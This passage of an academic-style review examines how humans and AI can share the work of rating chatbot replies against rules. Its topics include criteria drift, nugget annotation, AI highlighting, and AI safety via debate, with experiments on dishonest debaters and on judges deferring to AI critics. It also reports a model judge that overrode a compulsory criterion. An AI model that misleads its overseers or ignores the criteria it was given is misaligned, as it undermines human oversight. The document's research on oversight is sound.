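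Other revisions went badly wrong. For example, the prompting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Interpreters may well agree about whether a reply contains a song, but neither method measured agreement with what the rule's author wanted, and the paper acknowledges that more consistent judgments are not necessarily closer to that intent.

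These results support both sides of the argument about rule explanation. Interpretive guidance made the judges more consistent, which is what an organisation wants from an explanation. But when the scenarios stay the same, agreement can rise only if some judges change their verdicts. One changed verdict can reduce a scenario's entropy by at most 0.72, when a lone dissenter joins the other four. For the rule about unsupported assumptions, the best strategy reduced average entropy by 0.19 across 5,000 scenarios, so the five models must have changed at least about 1,300 of their 25,000 verdicts. The real number is probably higher, because changes that split a unanimous panel raise the average.

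Nobody can say how many of those changes met the effect condition, because the scenarios had no answer key and the narrow and broad strategies are both reasonable ways to read a rule. Withholding guidance wouldn't have been neutral either, because all five models tended towards broad readings without it. The strength of that tendency varied by model, and some rules reversed it.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked seven language models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide freedom of assembly cases, and compared the predictions with the court's actual decisions. When a retrieval system gave the models passages or concepts from the court's doctrine, their outcomes and reasons moved substantially closer to the court's. So legal explanation can improve verdicts, at least where a court has the authority to decide what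 counts as better. But the retrieval system chose the material to fit each case, so it would fail the input condition, and its choice of doctrine could itself favour one side.

### Criteria that people form as they judge

A second argument for this view is that people often don't have complete criteria until they have judged some cases. Caputo writes that in the common law, each application to new facts makes the underlying rule more specific. If raters also learn what they want by judging cases, an AI that explains a criterion in advance is explaining an incomplete one.

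Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. It suggests criteria, the user edits them and grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match the grades. The researchers watched nine practitioners, recruited through Twitter, use it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The standard task was to check whether a model had correctly extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

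Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant wasn't sure whether the model could take "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike" and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

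The hashtag criterion also shows that a rule can sound clear even when people disagree about what it means. Everyone wanted no hashtags in the output. One participant meant that the model should ignore anything written as a hashtag, while another accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

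Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs. Their study of nine people on one short task can't establish anything that general. They had no comparison group working under fixed criteria and didn't measure how many final grades changed because the criteria drifted. They doubted that the criteria would have settled with more time, since participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They also cite earlier research finding that teachers often revise their marking schemes as they find common errors.

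Another limit matters more for oversight. The participants were developing their own criteria, so they were entitled to change their minds, but a rater who applies OpenAI's rules is not. If she starts by failing replies that state a range by body weight and becomes more lenient after seeing fifty of them, she may have found a flaw in the rule, or she may just have become used to breaches of it. She should report the change to her organisation in either case, but only the rule's author should decide which explanation is right.

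Drift is therefore a problem for case-blind explanation. An explanation written beforehand can't include what raters will learn from the cases, and a confident one may stop them from noticing that the rule needs work. If a rater goes back to the AI with a new question, it will usually come from the case in front of her and reveal that case, as happened when a rater asked about a parent who had just given a child's weight.

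### Fitting the law and the facts to each other

A third argument comes from psychology. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon have argued that people derive a verdict from their reading of the rule and the facts, but that the verdict they are leaning towards also affects that reading. As a person starts to favour one verdict, she comes to see both the law and the facts as supporting it. Simon calls this coherence-based reasoning.

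Their *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999) tested the idea with college students and an invented libel case. An investor named Smith had posted a warning about a software company, Quest, on an online bulletin board. After the company collapsed, it sued him. Some disputed points were factual, such as whether the warning was true and whether it had caused the collapse. Another, closer to a question of law, was whether an online bulletin board is more like a newspaper, which favoured the company, or a telephone system, which favoured Smith.

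Before the students knew anything about the case, they rated their agreement with similar arguments presented separately. A student's view on one point barely predicted her views on the others. Then they read the whole case, chose a winner and rated the arguments again. Their ratings had shifted to fit their verdicts. Students who found for Smith now tended to think that the warning was true, that it had not caused the collapse and that a bulletin board resembles a telephone system, while students who found for the company shifted the other way on all three points. Further testing showed that the shift had begun before they committed to a verdict.

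The two views moved together because each supported the same result, even though the telephone system has no bearing on whether Smith's warning was true. If raters reason this way, even a correct explanation of "individual" could breach the effect condition, because a rater who has learned that ranges by body weight count as "individual" might see the reply as more specific than it was. The facts of a case can also influence how someone reads a rule, as when photographs of a trampoline affected how Newsom thought about a word.

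The experiment doesn't show that rule explanations have this effect, because nobody explained the law to the students. It also used a single case, written so that reasonable people could decide it either way. When the evidence points strongly in one direction, people have less room to adjust their interpretation of it.

### How many cases would have to be hard

The best reply to this view comes from Hart's own account. Words have a core as well as a penumbra, and most uses of a rule may fall within the core. If a driver is accused of taking a car into the park, explaining "vehicle" leaves only factual questions, such as whether he drove in and whether the car was his. Under either reading of the dosing rule, a reply that tells a named patient to take 400 milligrams violates it, and a reply about the history of aspirin does not. An AI that explains the rule correctly in such easy cases does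 not choose the verdict.

The strength of the objection then depends on the share of cases that are hard, meaning that two permissible readings of the rule give different verdicts. To show that whoever explains the rule decides *most* verdicts, a critic would have to show that more than half of cases are hard. But the division of labour could fail at a much lower share, because it helps only in cases where raters would otherwise misread the rule.

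Let *h* be the share of hard cases. Let *m* be the share of the remaining cases in which an explanation corrects a misreading that would have produced the wrong verdict. Let *s* be the share of hard cases in which the explanation changes the verdict by choosing a reading for the rater. If one unauthorised choice is as bad as one misreading, explanation does more harm than good when *hs* is larger than (1 − *h*)*m*, or in other words when

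*h* > *m* / (*m* + *s*).

The rater who misread the rule in 80 of 1,000 replies gives an *m* of 8 percent. If raters were evenly divided between two readings and the AI imposed one of them, *s* would be one half. The threshold would then be about 14 percent, or one case in seven. It would be about 4 percent if misreadings affected only 2 percent of the settled cases, and about 29 percent if they affected 20 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that when raters already understand the rule well, a fairly small share of hard cases could defeat the arrangement.

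The results from He and colleagues give some idea of the real share of hard cases, though only for models. Even a rule near the bottom of their ranking, about respecting freedom of thought and religion, lacked consensus in 21 percent of scenarios. That is above the 14 percent threshold, but it surely overstates the share, because one dissenting model out of five was enough to break consensus, some dissents were probably mistakes, and many of the rules were much vaguer than the criteria a rater would normally get.

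Verdicts were more consistent under narrower rules. One of the 56 rules, similar to the dosing rule, forbade specific medical advice but allowed general medical discussion. When the researchers had a single model judge 1,000 scenarios under different strategies, its verdicts on this rule were among those that changed least, with a maximum entropy of 0.043, compared with 0.536 for a rule about existential risks. But most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with medicine, so they would pass under nearly any reading of the rule.

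The share of hard cases therefore depends on which cases reach the rater. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations are borderline under the dosing rule. If she reads all of them, 1 percent of her cases are hard. If an automatic filter sends her only the 50 that mention a dose, including those 10, the share is 20 percent. Misreadings would also be more common among the 50, which raises the threshold, so the larger share alone doesn't show that the threshold has been passed. But an organisation can't assume that the rater will see few hard cases just because the rule is easy to apply to conversations in general.

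The formula also counts every choice of reading as a harm, but a choice is a harm only if the AI made it without authority. If the rule's author has decided that ranges by body weight count as individual and has approved an explanation that says so, a rater who follows the explanation is applying the rule as it now stands. The share of hard cases, however large, would not count against this arrangement, provided the author decided first. The objection still fully applies to a chatbot that answers a rater's new question about a borderline case, because the chatbot then settles a point the author has not yet decided.

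## The view that people should keep the criteria and AI should help with the facts

In the opposite division of labour, people write and interpret the criterion, and the AI looks for the facts that bear on it, such as passages in a chatbot's reply or sources for a claim. The AI's role is roughly that of a jury in a trial. Supporters argue that a criterion expresses what some people want, so those people have an authority over it that no AI has. They add that AI systems are good at searching, matching and quoting, and that a person can check a quotation by opening the source.

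### Who has authority over a standard

Jain and colleagues ask whether people will still have anything to add once AI raters are better overall. One of their answers is that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI in cases defined by human preferences. If a woman prefers the shorter of two replies, an AI that predicts she will prefer the longer one is wrong, however capable it is. Jain and colleagues add that human values keep changing, so developers will still have to consult people about completely new situations.

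This is a good argument about preferences, but it covers less of a rater's work than it seems to. The rater in the dosing case is applying someone else's rule, so the authority belongs to the rule's author, or to the people on whose behalf he wrote it. Even the author has authority only over his aims. If his aim is to prevent overdoses, it is a question of fact whether forbidding dose ranges by body weight would prevent any.

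There is also some evidence that people write better criteria than models do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of chatbot replies that are hard to judge, often because the worse reply is longer or better formatted. For each pair, annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria from the user's request alone, so the criteria were case-blind. Seven models then picked the better reply, once using criteria they had written themselves and once using the human ones. Their accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human criteria. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 54.6 to 82.9 percent.

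In one case, a user asked for code to translate every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The human criteria required the reply to admit this, but the model's criteria required particular software libraries the user had never mentioned, so the judge rejected the honest reply.

The gap may not last. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) derived criteria automatically from about 36,600 examples in which people had preferred one reply to another. With the same judge on the same benchmark, these criteria gave 82.8 percent accuracy and human-written ones gave 83.1 percent. The training examples came from one of the collections behind the benchmark, which probably helped even though the researchers removed overlapping text. The largest remaining difference was on safety, the category that includes the dosing rule, where the derived criteria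 scored 83.8 percent and the human-written ones 92.5 percent. This result weakens the claim that people have to write the criteria themselves, but not the claim about authority, because the derived criteria still came from people's choices.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that automatically built criteria for judging the content of answers to research questions did significantly better than human-written ones in a direct comparison. But what a complete answer must include depends largely on what is known about the subject, which nobody has the authority to decide.

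### Writing down what an answer must contain

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a tool built on this division of labour. A nugget is one piece of information that an answer should contain or avoid. An expert chooses the nuggets, and a model only checks whether each answer contains them.

1. The expert reads answers from several AI systems in random order, without seeing the systems' names. She highlights passages that matter or types notes. In Dietz's example, she highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and types "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".
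2. She marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A model rewrites her note as a self-contained question, which she can edit. Here it asks how rising global demand for avocados has contributed to crime and law-enforcement problems in Mexico.
4. The model shows her which existing answers match the question, with quotations and grades. If the wording catches too much or too little, she changes it.
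5. The model checks every answer against every nugget and records the supporting passages. The expert compares the resulting ranking of systems with her own impression and can adjust the weights.

Dietz designed the tool as an alternative to two common arrangements. In the first, an AI grades an output and a person corrects the grade. Dietz expects reviewers to anchor on the AI's grade, especially when they are short of time. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, which makes the same argument less formally, cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. If a developer then trains the AI judge on the corrected grades, the training data will include the judge's own mistakes that reviewers approved.

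In the second arrangement, people grade without help. This removes the anchor, but Dietz thinks it makes the expert's task too hard. A single score for a long answer is difficult to produce and difficult for others to interpret. Experts also get tired, miss details and revise their standards as they go (criteria drift).

Asking the expert to act first is a sensible response to anchoring, but the tool is a prototype and Dietz reports no experiment with users. The expert still reviews a machine's proposal in the third step, and although the proposal is only about wording, it can shift the meaning. For example, an answer that gives demand in the United States as the only cause would fit the expert's note about popularity better than it would fit the question about global demand. In the fourth step, she may reword a nugget until the model finds what she had in mind, which adapts her criterion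 to how the model interprets it. She also writes her nuggets while looking at the answers, so they are not case-blind, and she could easily overlook an important point that every system left out.

Researchers have tested the matching step at TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared automatic rankings of AI systems with manual ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On a strict score for the most important nuggets, the average tau per topic was 0.490 when models both wrote and matched the nuggets, and 0.662 when they did only the matching. If ties are ignored, this means the rankings agreed on about 75 percent of pairs of systems in the first case and 83 percent in the second.

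The higher figure supports keeping people in control of the final list, but not Dietz's rule that people must go first, because models drafted those nuggets and people then edited them. Even at that figure, a fair amount of disagreement remains about matching alone. In the following year's results, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) again found that fully manual and fully automatic evaluation agreed least on the strict score for important nuggets.

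Evaluators already use this division of labour where manual work would take the most effort. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), people curated the nuggets for all the reports. Assessors matched nuggets by hand to reports of up to 2,000 characters, and a model did the matching for reports of up to 10,000.

### Highlighting for moderators and law students

Two earlier studies tested a more modest kind of help, in which software highlighted passages and people made the judgment. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at Google with moderators who reviewed user reports under more than 20 content policies. A language model, now several generations old, gave a verdict on each item and listed keywords that explained it. The moderators' screen highlighted those keywords in the text.

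Over two weeks, the moderators' recall (the share of real violations they caught) rose by 9 percentage points, and their precision (the share of items they flagged that were real violations) rose by 11 points. The time they took didn't change significantly.

The pilot had no randomly assigned comparison group. The moderators had chosen to use the feature, and Thomas and colleagues compared their work with the same people's work on different items in the previous two weeks. Practice or easier items could explain some of the gain. The paper also doesn't say how many violations the sample contained. Each period covered more than 500 items, and about 90 percent of reports in this queue turn out to be unfounded. At that rate, 500 items would include about 50 violations, and a 9-point rise would mean catching four or five more. That is too few to produce the reported significance level (*p* < 0.001),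 so the sample probably contained far more violations.

The highlighted words also came from the model's explanation of its own verdict. Thomas and colleagues warn that this kind of assistance could bias moderators towards agreeing with the model. If the model was usually right, agreeing with it would have raised both recall and precision, so the pilot can't show whether the moderators judged better or just followed the highlighting.

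In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment with 206 law students in early 2022. Each student read three complaints (the documents that set out a plaintiff's claims), answered questions about their contents and rated whether the plaintiff should win. One group had no help, a second had a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, a third had AI highlighting, and a fourth had both. The highlighting shaded each word according to how much that word had influenced the AI's summary.

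Highlighting alone cut the average time by 30 percent, from about 22 minutes to 16. The summary alone made no difference to the time, and students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in every group. The researchers also found no change in how students rated the plaintiff's case, even though the summaries stated the allegations as facts, for example that the defendant "discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race".

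This is encouraging, but Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when highlighting misses the passage that matters. With roughly 50 students in each group, it could also have missed a small shift in their opinions. Nobody explained the law to the students, so the study compares two kinds of help with documents and can't tell us how help with facts compares with help with rules.

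### Finding a passage already takes an interpretation

Unlike the law students' highlighting, Google's was based on a rule that the moderators had to apply, but the model used a slightly different version of it. To fit all the policies into one prompt, Thomas and colleagues simplified them and made them broader, so that the model would miss less. In their example, a policy against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race might become a ban on talking about a person's race at all. A model using that prompt would highlight words that the real policy allows.

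The same thing would happen with the dosing rule. Suppose the rater asks an AI to highlight any passage that gives individual advice. On the narrow reading, the AI should highlight nothing in the father's conversation. On the broad reading, it should highlight "20 kilograms" and "10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram". The AI has to use one reading or the other, so if the rater sees no highlighting, she may conclude that the reply is fine, although she has learned only which reading the AI used.

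She can't discover this by checking the quotations, because they would be accurate on either reading. Nagl (2026) writes of AI grading, in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, that "a quote shows the passage, not that the criterion is met". Jain and colleagues found that raters did best with search results and quotations alone, but those raters were checking whether sentences were true, a criterion that needs much less interpretation than "individual".

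### Splitting a criterion into narrower questions

The natural response is that the rule's author should ask the AI narrower questions, which a rater could otherwise answer for each reply, instead of asking it to find individual advice. These questions are whether the user described a particular patient (*q*₁), whether the reply gave a dose range by body weight (*q*₂), and whether it stated an amount for that patient (*q*₃).

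The narrow reading then becomes "violates if *q*₃", and the broad reading becomes "violates if *q*₃, or if both *q*₁ and *q*₂". In the father's case, the answers to *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are yes, yes and no. The AI can give these answers without knowing which reading the author has chosen, so the split separates the facts from the interpretation, at least in this case.

The person who writes the criteria should also decide how the answers are combined. Models given good human criteria often weigh them in their own way, and Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 85 percent partly for this reason. In one case, a model judge noted that a reply failed a compulsory requirement for complete code, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Nagl recommends that ordinary software, not the model, add up the points and convert them into a grade.

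The narrower questions also have to be about facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o graded three AI-written judgments from a Polish legal exam, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. According to Nagl, GPT-4o gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the human committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Much of the difference came from the marks for using legal provisions and for the flow of logic. A grader can't simply look up whether an argument flows logically, so an AI that scores this criterion is making a judgment rather than checking a fact.

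AI judges do better with yes-or-no questions. Nagl reports a benchmark in which attorneys wrote yes-or-no questions for grading legal research answers. AI judges agreed with the attorneys' majority view at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64, but this comparison favors the AI because a majority view is steadier than one person's.

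But Nagl finds that splitting criteria into ever smaller items doesn't always help. One reason is that mistakes accumulate. If an AI answers each question correctly 97 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all three dosing questions right in about 91 percent of conversations. With ten questions, the figure falls to about 74 percent, though some mistakes wouldn't change the verdict.

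A list of criteria can also miss what makes an answer good as a whole. In another study that Nagl reviews, attorneys judged legal answers written at three levels of quality. They recovered the intended order almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely when they scored the answers against a list of criteria. The researchers had created the levels by prompting a model, so the differences may have been unusually easy to see in a direct comparison.

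Rule authors may want help with the splitting itself, and this brings AI back into the criteria. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets people write their own scoring criteria, which an AI then grades and suggests ways to improve. In an experiment with 36 people, the tool led to better criteria than simpler tools did, according to scores that mostly came from a language model. If such a tool suggested *q*₂ to the dosing rule's author, it would draw his attention to the broad reading. *GroundWork* (2026), a study of how experts reason with evidence, raises a different concern. Experts come to understand documents partly by working through them, so a system that splits up the material automatically can bypass the work through which they notice context.

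Narrower questions also have borderline cases. If the reply had added that most parents use one small spoonful "for a boy of about that size", *q*₃ would be as debatable as the original rule. The author could ask separately whether the reply mentioned a quantity and whether it linked the quantity to the boy's size, and most people would answer yes to both. He would then have to decide whether the two together violate the rule. He is the right person to decide this, but he can do so in advance only for cases he has imagined.

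Suppose the chatbot gives no range but sends the father to an online dose calculator. The answers to the three questions are then yes, no and no, so the reply passes under both formulas even though it lets him work out his son's dose. A catch-all question, such as whether anything else in the reply helped the user settle on an amount, would cover the calculator, but it is about as vague as the rule it was meant to replace. For exams, Nagl proposes sending answers that nobody foresaw to the examiner, who reads every script anyway.

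A rater who relied on the AI's answers would have trouble noticing such a reply. She can check a "yes" in seconds by reading the quotation, but a "no" comes without one, so she can confirm it only by reading the whole conversation. If she finds the calculator, the author can add a fourth question. Nagl would then have him regrade everything judged under the old list. The AI makes this much easier because it can answer the new question for all 1,000 conversations without anyone rereading them.

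## The view that AI should help with both and be checked by opposition or by routing cases

Limiting AI to either the rule or the facts has proved difficult because help with one can influence the other. An AI that explains "individual" can settle the father's case before anyone reads it, and an AI that highlights passages has to interpret "individual" to choose them. Some researchers would therefore let AI help with both meaning and fact, and limit its influence in some other way. One proposal is to give the AI an opponent who is rewarded for exposing its errors. Another is to let the AI decide the cases on which it is reliable and have people decide the rest.

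### How a debate is supposed to expose errors

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. It works as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
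4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the dosing case, the debaters would argue over whether the chatbot's reply breaks the rule. They could dispute what the father wrote, the facts about paracetamol and what "individual" means. Both see the conversation and give reasoning and a verdict, so debate fails the input condition completely. The other debater is the only protection against a misleading argument.

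The incentive argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one debater says that the father never gave his son's weight, the other can win by quoting "20 kilograms". A debater gains nothing from a lie that its opponent can refute this way. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds, training the two against each other will end with both telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version of the argument. If a debate protocol reliably decides some class of questions, the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time.

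A short debate can also settle a question that the judge has no time to investigate. Suppose one debater claims that 80 of 1,000 replies give a dose range by body weight, and the judge has time to read only one reply. The debater must state a count for each half of the replies, and the two counts must add up to 80. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent picks a half whose count is wrong. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits they are arguing about a single reply, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

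More generally, the first debater wins if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

where *q* is the question, the *x*s are the debaters' statements in order and *H* is the judge's decision. In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, that leads the judge to accept. The judge reads only one line of argument, but two strong debaters should choose the line on which the answer depends. With perfect play, a judge with modest computing power could decide any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than the class of problems whose answers such a judge could check directly. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether human judges are good enough.

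Their own experiment used no people. An image classifier tried to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the classifier picked the honest program's digit 88.9 percent of the time. That figure fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest program did not have to name its false digit in advance. A rater could similarly require each debater to state at the start what it takes "individual" to mean, so that it can't change its reading halfway through.

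### What the experiments found

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In many versions, the researchers assign the AI its answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

Early experiments with human judges gave mixed results. As Carro and colleagues recount, two studies in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Debate then did better than consultancy in 2023 and 2024 studies where the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge could not see. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, add that human judges made many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A rater assessing the father's conversation is in a different position because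 she can read it herself.

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online as judges for five experiments about little-known developments in science and technology, and hid no text from them. Each person chose between two statements, for example that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, or that it only supported exploratory research. In the basic debate condition, people then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

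This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 507 suggests. The percentages in the debate condition fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. They started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of the rise could have come from some of them guessing again. The final 53 out of 92 is also not clearly better than guessing. The main text includes no direct test of debate against consultancy, and the gap between their final accuracies is small enough to be due to chance.

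Voting seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers, weighted by confidence, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8 percent before people read a debate to 65.3 percent after. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of these models probably knew the relevant facts already. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

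Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when an opponent is useful. Weaker models labelled stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems as right or wrong, and a developer could use such labels as rewards in training. In the debate condition, one model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic, which is a fairer comparison than making a consultant argue for an answer it would have rejected.

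Debate improved the labels for three of the five pairs of models, by about 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims independently. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. One of these judges did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the result is a warning for human oversight too, because an opponent can make a judge less careful by making checking look like somebody else's job.

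Rebuttals made little difference. Judges who saw only the critic's first message did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. The benefit therefore came from a single independent critique. This is useful for an organisation that wants an inexpensive check, but it gives little support to the idea that back-and-forth debate brings out the truth.

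The critic may not need to be an adversary either. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the exact point on which their reasoning differed, and either could change its answer. Averaged across the test conditions, weak AI judges chose the right answer 62.1 percent of the time after collaboration, 49.2 percent after debate, and 57.0 percent when they read only the models' independent advice.

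But the judges contributed very little to the 62.1 percent. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues analysed, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, whether it was right or wrong. The figure therefore mainly measures how often the models agreed on the correct answer after discussion. The better model in each pair had been right 64.6 percent of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which model that was could have done slightly better by always accepting its initial answer. For one pair of models, Jiang and colleagues also tried more capable judges, which did about 3 points better with debate.

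Collaboration also removes the protection that an opponent is supposed to provide. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. If both models misread the dosing rule in the same way, they would agree at once, and a rater who trusted their agreement would have no reason to check further.

### When the disagreement is about the rule

All of these experiments used questions with a known answer and an undisputed criterion, such as whether a statement was true or a program passed its tests. Researchers need such questions to score the judges, but the results provide little evidence about debates over what a rule means. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the problem early, asking whether it is still easier to tell the truth than to lie when statements are hard to fact-check. Irving and colleagues thought someone could reasonably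 expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. Elasky and colleagues leave tasks graded against written criteria to future work.

Suppose the debaters are now counting replies that break the dosing rule, and they narrow their disagreement to the father's conversation. One points out that the father gave a weight and the reply gave a range per kilogram. The other points out that the reply never states an amount for the boy. They have found the right conversation, but the rater can't tell from reading it who should win. Both statements are true, so the difficulty of lying gives neither debater an advantage.

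Opposition can still expose some errors about a rule. If a debater claims that the rule allows correct doses, its opponent can point out that the text has no such exception. If the rule's author has already approved an example in which a dose range by body weight breaks the rule, a debater can quote it. So debate could correct misreadings where a settled reading exists, as the effect condition allows, but in Hart's penumbra debaters have nothing comparable to quote.

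The formal work on debate doesn't solve this problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude statements with no definite truth value from their model of how a person might check an AI's claims. They also note that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. That makes sense if the judge wrote the rule and has the authority to say what "individual" means. But if the judge is an ordinary rater, whichever reading she finds more persuasive counts as correct, and the debaters are rewarded for persuading her.

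Irving and colleagues suggest a possible solution, though they had a different problem in mind. They want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can show that the ignorance is justified. When a rule's interpretation is open, the best answer is that the rule doesn't settle the matter. A debater could defend this answer by showing that both readings fit the text and the author's examples, and its opponent could win by finding an example that rules one of them out. The rater would then send the unsettled cases to the author. It is unknown whether training would produce debaters that argue this way, and none of the three 2026 experiments gave judges such an option.

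The study of AI judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closer to a debate about meaning. It used 15 appeal decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each had at least one dissenting judge, so competent lawyers had disagreed about the answer. The AI judges received a summary of the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side. Because the facts were the same for both sides, the advocates argued mostly about the law and how it applied.

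Four language models of differing ability wrote the arguments. Each wrote for both sides of every case, and the researchers paired the arguments at random. If a judge decided only on the merits, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure a judge's persuadability by a pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of times each advocate won and *n* is the number of contests between them. The value is 0 if they won equally often and 0.5 if one of them always won.

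All 20 judge set-ups were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the advocates were most unequal, the stronger one won 63 to more than 90 percent of the time. The large proprietary models were harder to persuade than the large open-weight ones.

Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should respond to good arguments. A low score isn't always a good sign, because a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one would also let each advocate win about half the time. But the law in a case doesn't change with the skill of the person arguing it. If the same facts and the same rule produce a different verdict because a different model wrote the argument, the help violates the effect condition, unless the weaker argument had left the judge with a misreading.

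Suttle and Lillis also tried to find out whether the stronger advocates won by making better points or by presenting them better. In one version of the experiment, they gave the advocates a summary of the real parties' arguments. This should have narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates if the weak ones had been missing the best points. For most judges the average gap changed little, which suggests that presentation mattered a good deal, although a weak advocate might also make poor use of a good point.

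These percentages don't transfer directly to debate. Irving and colleagues train a model against an equally capable opponent, which removes the difference in skill, and their debaters can answer each other, which these advocates could not. The judges were also AI models, not people. But even between equal debaters, one reading of a rule may be easier to argue for than the other. In the dosing case, the debater defending the broad reading can talk about accidental overdoses, while its opponent has to defend a distinction between a range and an amount.

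### Dividing the work by case

In the second alternative, the organisation uses the AI's confidence to decide who judges each case, so the AI does not need to give arguments. Jain and colleagues also tried this with their raters, alongside a one-turn debate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to divide the cases and tested the result on fact-checking.

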